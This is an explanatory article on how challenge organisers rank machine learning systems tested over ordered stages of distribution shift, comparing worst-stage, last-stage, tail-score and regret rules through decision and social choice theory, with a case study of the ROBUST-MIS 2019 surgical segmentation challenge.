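# Ranking machine learning systems by their worst result across ordered test stages

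## What does it mean to rank systems by their worst stage?

Researchers compare machine learning systems largely through challenges, which are competitions where organisers set a task, provide example data for training, and score all entries on the same hidden test data. Medical imaging uses them heavily. In *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care*, Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018) counted 150 challenges up to the end of 2016. Of the tasks in them, 70% were segmentation, which means outlining an organ, a tumour or an instrument in an image. Later work treats the winner as the state of the art, so it matters a lot how organisers calculate the ranking from the test results.

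Some challenges test each system in stages, using test sets that differ more and more from the training data. For example, the three stages of the Endoscopic Vision Challenge's *Robust Endoscopic Instrument Segmentation Challenge 2019* (ROBUST-MIS) used surgical video from the same patients as the training data, then from new patients having the same type of surgery, then from a different type of surgery. To turn each system's several scores into one ranking, organisers can average them, use only the score from the final stage, or use the lowest score. Ranking by the lowest score puts the system whose lowest score is highest in first place, and this may well not be the system with the best average.

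Organisers hide the test data because entrants who can see their test score and resubmit will soon tune their systems to that data. *Challenge design roadmap* (Escalante, Guyon and colleagues, 2024) therefore advises organisers to run two phases. During development, teams submit as often as the rules allow and follow a public leaderboard. In the final phase, each team submits once, and the organisers score that entry on a fresh test set.

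Even if the test data are secret, they may come from the hospital that supplied the training data, in which case a buyer at another hospital learns little from a high score. A difference between the training data and the test data is called distribution shift. The scanner, the patients, the type of operation or the way local experts draw the correct answer may differ. In *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025) tried to separate two of these causes, using images of multiple sclerosis lesions from four centres and outlines by seven annotators. Annotation habits were the main cause of the loss in performance when they switched annotators (about 7.4%), and scanner and protocol were the main cause when they switched centres (about 6.5%). The spread around both figures was larger than the figures themselves.

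### How an average hides a failure

Systems typically perform modestly worse on unfamiliar data. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a systematic review, compared results at the original institution and at an outside one for the 77 studies that allowed the comparison, and found an average drop of 6%. In *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025), four image classifiers were trained to detect metastases on slides from four hospitals. On slides from a fifth hospital, they scored about 7% lower on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates positive from negative cases.

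Results in the 77 studies varied widely around those averages, from a 4% improvement to a 44% fall. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found only six studies that met their criteria, too few to settle much. In one of the six, a detector of neck fractures caught about the same share of fractures on outside data as before (86% against 85%), but its specificity, the share of patients without a fracture whom it correctly clears, dropped from 94% to 70%. Specificity rose in two of the other five studies.

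Pooling test cases can hide a failure that affects only a small share of them. In the *Shifts* (2021) benchmark, one model for predicting how vehicles will move had an error of 0.818 on familiar data, 0.960 on shifted data, and 0.835 on the pooled test set. The shifted error is 17% above the familiar one, but the pooled error is only 2% above it. Judging from these figures, shifted cases made up about 12% of the test set, and someone who saw only the pooled error would think the model had hardly any problem.

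The largest test of this kind in medical imaging had similar results. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 41 brain tumour segmentation models at 32 institutions on six continents. It used the Dice score, which measures the overlap between a predicted and a reference region, from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). The top-ranked model had a median Dice score above 0.9 at most sites, but it failed on individual patients and did worse at several institutions. Some of those failures came from hospitals that had contributed training data, so unfamiliarity with a hospital's data can't fully explain them.

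Zenk and colleagues also found that the best models scored close together at any one institution, while scores varied much more between institutions. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a similar pattern for chest X-rays, where the size of a model's performance drop depended more on the pairing of training and test datasets than on the choice of model. A low score at one stage can therefore reflect the stage as much as the system.

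### From case results to a rank

A staged ranking takes four steps.

1. The organisers score each case. For segmentation that usually means a Dice score, twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. If the system marks 100 pixels, the reference has 100 pixels and 80 of them coincide, the result is 0.8.
2. They condense the case results of each stage into a stage score, most simply by taking the mean. Write $s(i,k)$ for the score of system $i$ on stage $k$, with stages numbered from 1 to $K$ by intended distance from the training data.
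3. They condense the $K$ stage scores of each system into one number.
4. They sort the systems by that number.

Organisers could instead rank the systems on every case and then average the ranks, but Maier-Hein and colleagues found that only 1% of tasks with a ranking on a single measure used this method, while 76% aggregated first. When they recomputed the 2015 segmentation challenges with a different aggregation method, almost all teams changed places in some of them.

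The worst-stage rule is a choice at step 3. Each system gets its lowest stage score,

$$W(i) = \min_k s(i,k),$$

and the highest $W$ wins. A reader should look at $W$ to learn how low a system's average performance gets in any of the tested conditions. The stage where system $i$ reaches that minimum is its weakest stage, and two systems can have different ones.

The last-stage rule also operates at step 3, but it keeps only the score $s(i,K)$, so even a very bad result at an earlier stage doesn't affect the ranking. It suits someone who wants to know how a system performs at the stage furthest from its training data.

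A within-stage tail score is calculated in step 2. The organisers take a low percentile of the case results in a stage instead of their mean. The 5th percentile, for example, is the value that only 5% of the cases fall below. Suppose a stage has 100 cases. One system scores 0.80 on every case, and another scores 0.88 on 90 cases and 0.08 on the other ten. Both have a mean of 0.80, but the 5th percentile is 0.80 for the first system and 0.08 for the second. The tail score measures how bad the bad cases are within one set of conditions and does not compare stages.

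Organisers can combine these rules because the rules act at different steps. ROBUST-MIS 2019 computed a tail score on its last stage, so its ranking is easy to mistake for a worst-stage ranking.

### Three systems, three winners

The following scores are invented.

| System | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Mean | Last stage | Worst stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.60 | **0.79** | 0.60 | 0.60 |
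| B | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.70 | **0.70** |
| C | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.757 | **0.74** | 0.66 |

System A ranks first by the mean. C ranks first by the last-stage rule, and A ranks last. B ranks first by the worst-stage rule, and C ranks second. The table has no tail scores because computing them requires the case results, not just the stage scores.

System C scores lowest on stage 2, at 0.66. The worst-stage rule ranks C by that score, while the last-stage rule uses its higher score on stage 3. If all three systems had done worst on stage 3, the two rules would have produced the same ranking.

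No system in the table is at least as good as another on every stage. If one were, and strictly better somewhere, it would dominate the other, and decision theorists agree that a choice should respect dominance. The hard part, as *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) puts it, is the choice among options that nothing dominates. A, B and C are all in that position, which is why the winner depends entirely on the rule. (The worst-stage rule can also miss dominance. Two systems with the same lowest score tie, even if one of them is better on all the other stages.)

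The average and the worst stage can also rank real systems differently. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) gives the accuracy of several training methods on small photographs at eleven levels of low light. From the mildest level to the most severe, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 18.7% with ordinary training, and from 58.1% to 22.5% with invariant risk minimisation, a method meant to make a model rely on features that hold across environments. Ordinary training has the higher average over the eleven levels, 57.8% against 50.4%. Both methods do worst at the last level, where the invariant method leads by almost four points. That lead is a weak reason to prefer it, because the invariant models differ from one another by about as much and both accuracies are too low to be of much use. Ordinary training also lost almost no accuracy over the first three increases in severity, so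 a benchmark that stopped there would have missed the large drop that followed.

### Why anyone would care about the worst case

The case for the worst-stage rule comes from decision theory. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald studied a decision maker whose loss depends on her action and on an unknown state of the world. She can minimise her expected loss if she can put probabilities on the states. Otherwise, Wald thought it reasonable to choose the action whose largest possible loss is smallest. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, write this as the minimum over actions of the maximum loss over states. The worst-stage rule is the same rule with systems as the actions, stages as the states and $1 - s(i,k)$ as the loss. It is usually called maximin because minimising the largest loss is equivalent to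 maximising the lowest score.

Decision makers often don't know which conditions a system will face. A hospital that buys a segmentation system may replace its scanners in three years, and a vendor with two hundred customers can't predict the next customer's conditions. For such users, the worst-stage score is a lower bound on the expected score, because the expected score under any mixture of the three stages is a weighted average of the stage scores. Leaving aside error in the measured scores, a buyer can count on an expected score of at least 0.70 from system B, but only 0.60 from system A.

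The floor holds only for mixtures of the tested stages, so B could still score below 0.70 at a hospital unlike all three. Dominitz and Manski criticize challenges in general on this point, arguing that a score on one pre-specified test set yields no general lesson and that an evaluator should consider every population that might be the one of interest. Three stages cover very few populations. The floor also applies only to averages within a stage, so it is no guarantee for any particular patient. Wald, too, averaged the loss within each state before he looked for the worst state. Manski and Tetenov (2023), in *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance*, see no compelling reason to look only at the mean within a state and suggest quantiles of the loss as well, which is roughly what a tail score provides.

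One objection to ranking by the worst stage is that the worst case may be rare. Wald pictured the decision as a game against an opponent, and *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) objects that someone who follows his rule "treats all situations with extreme pessimism", as if a malevolent Nature picked the state. If 90% of a hospital's cases resemble stage 1 and 5% resemble each of the others, its expected score is 0.90 with A and 0.79 with B. Under the worst-stage rule, the hospital would choose B and lose 0.11 on average to protect against conditions it seldom meets.

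Leonard Savage, reviewing Wald's book in 1951, also found the rule too conservative and proposed a different measure, regret. In a benchmark, regret is the gap between a system's score on a stage and the best score any ranked system reached on that stage. The system with the smallest maximum regret ranks first. The largest regret is 0.14 for A, 0.12 for B and 0.19 for C. B ranks first again, but A moves up from last place to second because, on a stage where no system did well, regret counts only how far A fell below the best score.

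Most users also know something about the conditions they will meet, even if they can't give exact frequencies, and even limited knowledge can change the ranking. B has the highest expected score of the three only if stage 1 conditions make up less than about 23% of the cases. Suppose a hospital knows only that at least half of its cases will resemble stage 1. It can apply Wald's rule to the other half by assuming that all of it falls on each system's weakest stage. C then has an expected score of 0.765, A has 0.76, and B has 0.75.

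## When does taking the minimum change the ranking?

In the invented table of systems A, B and C, the worst-stage rule and the last-stage rule picked different winners, and they did so only because C scored lowest on stage 2. Often the two rules cannot disagree at all. Suppose that every system's scores fall or stay level from each stage to the next:

$$s(i,1) \ge s(i,2) \ge \dots \ge s(i,K) \quad \text{for every system } i.$$

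Then none of system $i$'s scores is below $s(i,K)$, and $s(i,K)$ is itself one of those scores, so

$$W(i) = \min_k s(i,k) = s(i,K).$$

If no system scores lower on an earlier stage than on the last one, stage $K$, then each system's minimum is its last-stage score. Ranking by the minimum therefore gives the same result as ranking by the last stage alone, ties included. Changing scores on stages 1 to $K-1$ doesn't affect the ranking as long as none of them falls below the same system's score on stage $K$.

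The assumption is stronger than necessary. Scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.60 rise between the second and third stages, but the last score is still the minimum. The ranking can change only if some system scores lower on an earlier stage than on the last one. Let $d(i) = s(i,K) - W(i)$ be the difference between system $i$'s last score and its worst score. This is 0 for A and B, and 0.08 for C. If system $i$ leads system $j$ on the last stage, the worst-stage rule reverses them exactly when $d(i) - d(j)$ is larger than that lead. C leads B by 0.04 on stage 3, which is less than 0.08, so C falls behind B. C leads A by 0.14, so it stays ahead of A.

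A reader with the full table of stage scores can check whether the minimum could have mattered by looking in each row for a score below the last one. If organisers publish only the average for each stage, outsiders can't tell whether the worst-stage ranking differs from the last-stage ranking. In the A, B, C table, the average score falls from 0.86 on stage 1 to 0.76 on stage 2 and 0.68 on stage 3, so the difficulty order matches the shift order, yet C's low score on stage 2 determines which system wins.

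The check also has to use the same kind of stage score as the ranking. Suppose a system scores 0.90 on 90 of the 100 cases in stage 2 and 0.10 on the other ten, then 0.70 on every case in stage 3, the last stage. Its mean falls from 0.82 to 0.70, but its 5th percentile rises from 0.10 to 0.70. The last stage is therefore the system's weakest by mean score but not by 5th percentile.

The proof applies only to scores that already exist. A team that knows in advance that it will be ranked by its last-stage score may tune its system for the conditions it expects there and let its performance on familiar data fall. Under the worst-stage rule, this stops helping once the stage 1 score drops below the stage 3 score. The worst-stage rule may therefore have influenced what teams built even in a challenge where applying it to the final scores did not change the ranking.

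### Scores have to mean the same on every stage

The last-stage rule compares systems on a single test set, while the worst-stage rule also compares scores from different stages. Calling stage 2 C's weakest stage assumes that 0.66 on stage 2 is a worse result than 0.74 on stage 3. Suppose the organisers had picked slightly easier images for stage 2 and every system had scored 0.05 higher there. C's lowest score would then be 0.71, and C would beat B, which would still have 0.70 from stage 3. The worst-stage ranking would have a new winner, even though the gaps between systems at each stage and the rankings by the mean and by the last stage would be unchanged.

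Shifts of this size are easy to produce by accident. The Dice score depends on the size of the object, for instance. Take a square object with sides of $n$ pixels, and a system that draws a square of the right size one pixel too far to the left. The overlap is $n(n-1)$ pixels and each square has $n^2$, so the Dice score is

$$\frac{2n(n-1)}{2n^2} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}.$$

A one-pixel error gives a score of 0.99 for an object 100 pixels wide and 0.90 for one 10 pixels wide. If the later stage contains smaller instruments, scores there will be lower even when the systems draw just as accurately.

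In classification, the level of chance matters too. A system that guesses gets 25% right with four possible answers and 50% with two. If a system scores 70% on a four-answer stage and 75% on a two-answer stage, its lower score is on the four-answer stage. But it covered 60% of the distance from chance to a perfect score on that stage and only 50% on the two-answer stage, so the two-answer stage is its weakest after adjusting for chance.

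The highest realistically achievable score may also differ between stages. *CrossMoDA 2021 challenge* (Dorent, Kujawa and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition to outline a benign tumour and the cochleas (the organs of hearing) on a type of brain scan for which the teams had no annotated training examples. The best median Dice scores were 88.4% for the tumour and 85.7% for the cochleas. Full supervision, meaning training with annotations for that type of scan, reached 92.5% and 87.7%. The cochleas have the lower score, but the tumour is the weak point relative to full supervision, with a gap of 4.1 points against 2.0. These are two structures in the same scans, not two stages, but stages that contain different objects raise the same problem.

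Labels cause a further problem that rescaling cannot fix. Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018), in *Is the winner really the best?*, the preprint of their survey of challenges, recalculated rankings for the few 2015 segmentation tasks that had outlines by more than one annotator. Switching annotators changed the ranking in 15% of 13 comparisons with the mean Dice score, and in 46% with the Hausdorff distance, which measures the largest gap between two outlines. The sample is small, with comparisons from only four tasks, but if the stages have different annotators, the labels may change which system is ahead within a stage as well as moving all the scores up or down together.

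Rescaling all stages in the same way does no harm. Let $\varphi$ be any strictly increasing function. Since $\varphi$ keeps numbers in order, the smallest of the transformed scores is the transform of the smallest score,

$$\min_k \varphi(s(i,k)) = \varphi\left(\min_k s(i,k)\right),$$

and the systems keep their places. The mean has no such protection. Some researchers report the Jaccard index instead of the Dice score. It divides the shared area by the total area that the two regions cover, and it equals $D/(2-D)$ for a Dice score of $D$. Converting the nine scores in the A, B, C table leaves the worst-stage ranking at B, C, A. In the ranking by the mean, B and C swap places: B led by 0.760 to 0.757 before, and C leads by 0.617 to 0.615 after. (The guarantee applies to stage scores. If the organisers convert each case and then average, the new stage scores need not be the same function of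 the old ones on every stage, and the worst-stage ranking can change as well.)

### What social choice theory adds

Economists worked out this trade-off in the 1970s for a planner who must rank possible states of society, knowing how well off each person would be in each one. A challenge organiser has the same problem, with systems in place of states, stages in place of people and scores in place of welfare. Ranking by the mean corresponds to adding up everyone's welfare, and the worst-stage rule corresponds to judging a society by its worst-off member, as the philosopher John Rawls proposed.

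The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes two kinds of comparison between people. A level comparison shows whether one person is at least as well off in one state as another person is in some other state. A unit comparison shows how large one person's gain is relative to another's. Ranking by the minimum requires level comparisons, while ranking by the sum requires unit comparisons. Sen (1977), in *On Weights and Measures*, treats requirements on a ranking as limits on the information it can use. If a ranking has to stay the same when the numbers change in a certain way, it can't depend on any information that the change destroys.

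d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, used this idea to show what separates the two rules. They began with three conditions, which in benchmark terms are:

- The order of two systems depends only on the scores of those two systems (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- A system that is at least as good on every stage, and better on one, ranks higher (the strong Pareto principle).
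- Exchanging the labels of the stages changes nothing (anonymity).

If each stage may have its own unknown zero point but a gain of 0.01 means the same at every stage, adding a different constant to each stage's scores must not change the ranking. d'Aspremont and Gevers proved that the sum is the only rule that meets both this requirement and the three conditions. For a fixed number of stages, the sum and the mean give the same ranking. If instead only levels are comparable across stages, applying the same increasing transformation to every stage's scores must not change the ranking. With this requirement and two further conditions, d'Aspremont and Gevers derived leximin, which is the minimum with a method for breaking ties. The theorems assume at least three alternatives and allow any combination of scores, including negative ones, so they don't apply literally to Dice scores, which lie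 between 0 and 1. They are still a good guide to what an organiser assumes by choosing one rule or the other.

If each stage has its own scale, unrelated to the others, Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem applies. Under independence and the strong Pareto principle, the only rules left are dictatorships, in which one person's strict preference always decides the ranking. The last-stage rule, with earlier stages to break ties, is a dictatorship of stage $K$. d'Aspremont and Gevers object that only a name sets the dictator apart. That objection is much weaker for a benchmark, because the organisers have a reason to single out stage $K$, which they built to be the furthest from the training data. The last-stage rule is a reasonable choice for organisers who don't trust comparisons between stages.

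Anonymity is also a poor fit for ordered stages, because shuffling the three columns of scores leaves every system's minimum unchanged. Organisers may work hard to arrange the stages by distance from the training data, but a worst-stage ranking doesn't use that order.

More precise scores would still need to be comparable. In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) points out that Arrow's impossibility persists when each person's welfare is measured on a numerical scale but can't be compared with anyone else's. Ranking different people's welfare levels is enough to escape it. He adds that the comparisons can be rough. One can accept that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, without putting everyone's welfare on one exact scale.

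The ranking in the A, B, C table also holds if the stages are only roughly comparable. Suppose one stage may be slightly easier than another, but the organisers are confident that the difference is less than 0.04 in score. Then the order is still B, C, A, whichever stage is easier. If they can only say that the difference is less than 0.06, B and C could swap places, and with a larger difference A could also overtake C. Organisers could report this kind of margin next to a worst-stage ranking with very little extra work.

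### Leximin and ties

The plain minimum leaves ties that most people would want to break. A system with scores of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.70 beats B on stages 1 and 2 and equals it on stage 3, yet both have a minimum of 0.70. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the systems' lowest scores, then their second-lowest scores if the lowest are equal, and so on. Here the second-lowest scores are 0.85 and 0.78, so the new system ranks above B.

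The difference matters most when one stage is too hard for every system. If the table had a fourth stage on which A, B and C all scored 0.30, they would tie under the worst-stage rule, and the other three stages would not affect the ranking. Leximin would compare the second-lowest scores and rank the systems B, C, A. The plain minimum violates one of the two further conditions that d'Aspremont and Gevers used for leximin, which is that a person to whom all the options are equally good (here, the fourth stage) should have no influence on the choice.

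However, leximin helps only when scores tie exactly. If A scored 0.31 on the fourth stage and the others 0.30, A would win under both rules, despite trailing B by 0.10 on stage 3. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, report the standard criticism of both rules, that they give absolute priority to the slightest gain of the worst off over potentially very large losses for everyone else. Dice scores computed to several decimals seldom tie, so on segmentation tasks leximin will nearly always give the same ranking as the plain minimum. It breaks ties more often where stage scores are counts of solved tasks.

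A result about pairs shows more clearly how extreme the priority is. Suppose systems P and Q have equal scores on all stages but two, where P scores 0.61 and 0.65 and Q scores 0.60 and 0.95. Someone with a strong concern for the weakest stage might prefer P. Hammond (1979), in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, showed that, under suitable conditions, a principle of equity that settles such two-person conflicts must settle all conflicts in the same way. In the version that d'Aspremont and Gevers prove, anyone who always sides with P in such cases, and accepts independence, strong Pareto and anonymity, is committed to leximin for any number of stages. With twenty stages, a lead of 0.01 on the weakest would then outweigh a deficit of 0.30 on each of the other nineteen. The proof assumes nothing about rescaling. Organisers who find the twenty-stage verdict absurd should probably also hesitate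 to prefer P to Q.

### Three repairs for stages that differ

If raw scores aren't comparable across stages, organisers could first convert them into the system's rank on each stage, its regret, or its drop from stage 1. The table gives the worst value of each for systems A, B and C. Lower is better in the last four columns.

| System | Worst-stage score | Worst rank | Largest regret | Largest regret without C | Largest drop from stage 1 |
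|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 3 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.70 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.66 | 3 | 0.19 | – | 0.21 |

Converting scores to ranks solves the scale problem completely, because an increasing transformation of the scores on one stage doesn't change the ranks on that stage. But every stage has a system in last place, so ties in worst rank are likely when there are few entrants and several stages. Here B comes last on stage 1, C on stage 2 and A on stage 3, so all three have a worst rank of 3. Breaking the tie as leximin does, by the second-worst rank and then the third, puts A first, C second and B third, which is the reverse of the worst-stage ranking.

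The reversal happens because ranks discard the size of the gaps. B scores 0.80 on stage 1 and A scores 0.60 on stage 3, but both are last on those stages, so both get a 3. The same information is lost within a stage when organisers rank the systems on each case and average the ranks, instead of averaging the scores first. Suppose X scores 0.80 on all three cases of a small stage, and Y scores 0.81, 0.81 and 0.30. X has the higher mean, 0.80 against 0.64. Y has the better average rank, because it wins two of the three cases and its failure on the third lowers it by only one place. Aggregating scores before ranking is therefore better when the ranking is supposed to penalise failures. Maier-Hein and colleagues also found that rankings on a single measure were more robust when organisers aggregated first.

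Ranks are most useful when stages or tasks use different measures, since a Dice score and a distance in millimetres have no meaningful minimum. Many language and general machine learning benchmarks mix measures in this way. In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) criticise averaging scores from different tasks and instead propose a set of voting procedures, which can also handle missing scores. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) reviews several other such proposals, including methods based on the Borda count, which adds up how many rivals a system beats on each task. On the A, B, C table, the Borda count puts A first and B last. d'Aspremont and Gevers consider it decent as a political procedure but a "nonstarter" for judging how well off people are, because neighbours in a ranking are always one step apart, however large or small the real difference.

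Savage's regret measure preserves the differences between systems' scores on each stage. Adding a constant to every score on a stage doesn't change the regrets, because the best score rises by the same amount as the others. If every system had scored 0.05 higher on stage 2, B would still rank first.

The drawback is that the order of two systems now depends on which others are entered. If C is removed, the best score on stage 3 drops from 0.74 to 0.70. A's largest regret falls from 0.14 to 0.10 while B's stays at 0.12, so A moves ahead of B even though neither system has changed. A team with system B would therefore have a motive to enter a second system that is excellent on stage 3, even one with no chance of winning, because it would push A down.

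A cleverer formula couldn't remove this flaw. By the 1977 theorem, a rule that meets all three basic conditions, and whose ranking stays the same when each stage's scores are shifted separately, must be the sum. Regret's ranking stays the same under these shifts, but regret isn't the sum, so it must violate one of the conditions, and independence is the relevant one here. D'Aspremont and Gevers recount a similar objection by Arrow to a method that rescales each person's welfare so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1, then adds up the results. Under that method, adding an option that everyone considers the worst can change the order at the top. Under regret, adding a system that is worst on every stage can't change the order of the others, because it never sets the best score, but adding a specialist that leads on one stage can.

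Ranking systems by their drop from stage 1 uses each system as its own reference, so no entrant can affect another's figure. B has the smallest drop, followed by C and then A, the same order as in the worst-stage ranking. But a system that scores 0.50 on every stage has a drop of zero and would win, which violates dominance because A, B and C all beat it on every stage. A team could also improve its rank by making its system worse on familiar data, which would shrink the drop. The scale problem remains too, since an easier stage 2 would still reduce the apparent drop there. The drop is worth reporting as a description of how a system degrades, but it is a bad way to pick a winner.

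When regret is measured from the best entrant, a new entrant can reverse the order of two others. Organisers can prevent this by measuring each system's shortfall from a fixed reference for each stage. The reference could be a second expert's score against the first expert's outlines, or the score of a model trained on data from that stage, like the full supervision figures in the CrossMoDA competition. With this method, a system that scores worse than another on every stage can't win.

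The ranking now depends heavily on the reference scores. Suppose a second expert scores 0.95, 0.80 and 0.85 on the three stages. The largest shortfall is 0.14 for C, 0.15 for B and 0.25 for A, so C wins. If the expert had scored 0.82 on stage 2, C's largest shortfall would have been 0.16 and B would have won. A difference of 0.02 between two human annotators is small, so organisers who rank by shortfall need to measure the reference carefully on every stage and fix it before they see any entries.

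## How did a surgical imaging challenge rank entries over three stages?

ROBUST-MIS 2019 had three test stages of rising difficulty, but the organisers computed all final rankings on stage 3 alone and did not take a minimum across the stages. *Comparative validation of multi-instance instrument segmentation in endoscopy* (Roß, Reinke and colleagues, 2021) describes "a ranking scheme that specifically measures the worst-case performance of algorithms", where the worst case means a system's worst frames within stage 3.

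The challenge concerned keyhole surgery, where the surgeon works from a video image of the inside of the abdomen. Software that knows where the instruments are could help to steer an assistance robot or to assess a surgeon's skill. The organisers set three tasks:

- Binary segmentation: mark every pixel that belongs to an instrument (ten teams).
- Multi-instance segmentation: do the same, and also separate the instruments from one another (seven teams).
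- Multi-instance detection: find each instrument and locate it roughly (six teams).

### Where the frames came from

All 10,040 annotated frames came from 30 bowel operations at Heidelberg University Hospital, ten each of three types. The organisers reserved the ten sigmoid resections, which remove the last bend of the colon, for stage 3. The other twenty operations were rectal resections and proctocolectomies (removals of the colon and rectum). The organisers set aside the two shortest videos from each of these two types for stage 2, to keep as much material as possible for training. They took every tenth annotated frame of the remaining sixteen videos for stage 1 and released the rest as training data.

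| Set | Operations | Frames | Frames without an instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 16 rectal resections and proctocolectomies | 5,983 | 17% |
| Stage 1 | the same 16 | 663 | 15% |
| Stage 2 | 4 others of the same two types | 514 | 13% |
| Stage 3 | 10 sigmoid resections | 2,880 | 23% |

Until the submission deadline, teams knew only that stage 3 would show an "unknown surgery". They handed in their software, and the organisers ran it on the test frames, so no team could label test images by hand.

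The number of frames makes the test sets look more varied than they are. According to Roß and colleagues, the organisers first sampled 4,456 frames at one per second. The preprint of the same study, *Robust Medical Instrument Segmentation Challenge 2019* (Roß, Reinke and colleagues, 2020), reprints the original design document, which gives one frame every 60 seconds. The design document must be right, because at one frame per second the 30 operations would total only 74 minutes of video, while at one per minute they would average about two and a half hours each.

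To exceed 10,000 frames, the organisers then added frames taken one second apart around the transitions between surgical phases in seven of the 30 operations. This added 5,584 frames, more than half of the data set. Two of the seven operations were sigmoid resections. If the seven contributed about equally, some 1,600 of the 2,880 frames in stage 3 come from two patients.

The dense sampling also makes parts of stage 1 very easy. Where frames are one second apart and every tenth one goes into the test set, the training data includes the same scene one second before and after each test frame. A high stage 1 score is therefore weak evidence of how well a system would do on a new patient, even at the same hospital.

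The stages also differed in their share of frames without instruments, which could have distorted the scores. The reference region in such a frame is empty, so the Dice score is 0 if the system marks even one pixel and undefined if it marks none. The design document therefore excludes empty frames from both segmentation tasks, which leaves roughly 560, 450 and 2,200 frames in the three stages. The detection task kept them. An empty frame can add false alarms but no correct detections, so the larger share in stage 3 may have lowered detection scores there for a reason unrelated to the type of surgery.

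### The ranking algorithm

For each segmentation task, the organisers ranked the teams as follows.

1. They scored each system on every stage 3 frame with two measures, the Dice score and the normalised surface Dice. The second compares outlines instead of areas and forgives small deviations, with a tolerance that the organisers set from the disagreement between five annotators. In the multi-instance task, an algorithm first paired each predicted instrument with one in the reference, and the frame's score was the average over instruments.
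2. They replaced every missing or undefined score with 0.
3. For the accuracy ranking, they compared each pair of systems with a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test at the 5% level, and ranked each team by how many of the others it significantly beat.
4. For the robustness ranking, they took the 5th percentile of each system's frame scores and ranked the teams by that.

Each of the two tasks had two measures and two kinds of ranking, which gave eight rankings. Detection added a ninth, based on the F1 score, which falls with every missed instrument and every false alarm. The organisers did not combine the nine into an overall ranking. In each ranking, the winner received €1,000 and the runner-up €125.

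The robustness ranking combines a tail score with the last-stage rule. It also penalises unreliable software because of the second step. A system that crashes on more than 5% of frames gets a 5th percentile of 0, however well it does on the others.

The accuracy ranking differs from a ranking by the mean. The Wilcoxon test takes the difference between two systems' scores on each frame, orders these differences by size, and checks whether the larger ones mostly favour the same system. Because the test uses only each difference's place in that order, a complete failure may weigh little more than a moderately bad result, and a system benefits from being slightly better on most frames. On stage 3 of the binary task, team haoyun had a higher mean Dice score than team fisensee (0.89 against 0.88) but a lower median (0.94 against 0.95), and fisensee won the accuracy ranking. Team www finished behind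 both caresyntax, which had the same mean, and SQUASH, which had a lower one.

All 45 pairwise comparisons in that ranking were statistically significant, so the entries had a clear order from first to tenth. That order is probably less secure than this suggests. With about 2,200 frames, even a tiny difference is significant, and the test assumes that cases are independent, but frames taken one second apart are not independent.

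Teams knew from the design document that only stage 3 would count for the prizes, but they could hardly tune a system to an operation the organisers had not named. The results show no sign that any team sacrificed performance on familiar data, since nearly every system did best on stage 1.

### How the two rankings disagreed

The table gives the official results by Dice score on stage 3. A dash means that the team did not enter the task.

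| Team | Binary: accuracy rank | Binary: 5th percentile | Binary: robustness rank | Multi-instance: accuracy rank | Multi-instance: 5th percentile | Multi-instance: robustness rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fisensee | 1 | 0.34 | 4 | 1 | 0.17 | 5 |
| haoyun | 2 | 0.52 | 1 | – | – | – |
| CASIA_SRL | 3 | 0.50 | 2 | 7 | 0.19 | 4 |
| Uniandes | 4 | 0.28 | 5 | 2 | 0.26 | 2 |
| caresyntax | 5 | 0.00 | 7 | 3 | 0.00 | 6 |
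| SQUASH | 6 | 0.22 | 6 | 4 | 0.22 | 3 |
| www | 7 | 0.49 | 3 | 4 | 0.31 | 1 |
| Djh | 8 | 0.00 | 7 | – | – | – |
| VIE | 9 | 0.00 | 7 | 6 | 0.00 | 6 |
| NCT | 10 | 0.00 | 7 | – | – | – |

In binary segmentation, fisensee ranked first on accuracy and fourth on robustness. Its median score was 0.01 higher than haoyun's, but its 5th percentile was 0.18 lower. Someone who wants to measure surgical skill from hours of video might still choose fisensee, since a few bad frames would hardly affect the total. For a robot that moves near the instruments, haoyun looks like the better choice, although its 5th percentile of 0.52 is still poor.

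The reversals in the multi-instance task were larger. Team fisensee dropped from first on accuracy to fifth on robustness, caresyntax dropped from third to joint last, and www rose from joint fourth to first. CASIA_SRL came last on accuracy, with a mean of 0.60 against fisensee's 0.76, but beat fisensee on robustness by 0.19 to 0.17. The robustness ranking therefore put CASIA_SRL ahead because it scored 0.02 higher on the bad frames, even though its mean was 0.16 lower. Economists criticise leximin for giving absolute priority to the worst off, and a tail score gives the same kind of priority to one point in the distribution of frames.

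The team www had good results, but it had visually checked its system on images from an earlier surgical challenge, and the rules forbade using other medical data for training or tuning. The organisers called this a grey zone and noted that it may have given the team an advantage in generalisation, which the robustness ranking was supposed to measure.

Four of the ten binary entries tied at 0.00, though they differed greatly in quality. Team caresyntax had a mean of 0.85 and scored at least 0.89 on three quarters of the frames, while Team NCT had a mean of 0.69 and scored below 0.58 on a quarter of them. The percentile shows only that about one frame in twenty or more had no overlap with the reference, so a system that fails completely on 6% of frames gets the same score as one that fails on 20%. The organisers could have separated the four by also reporting the share of frames with a score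 of 0.

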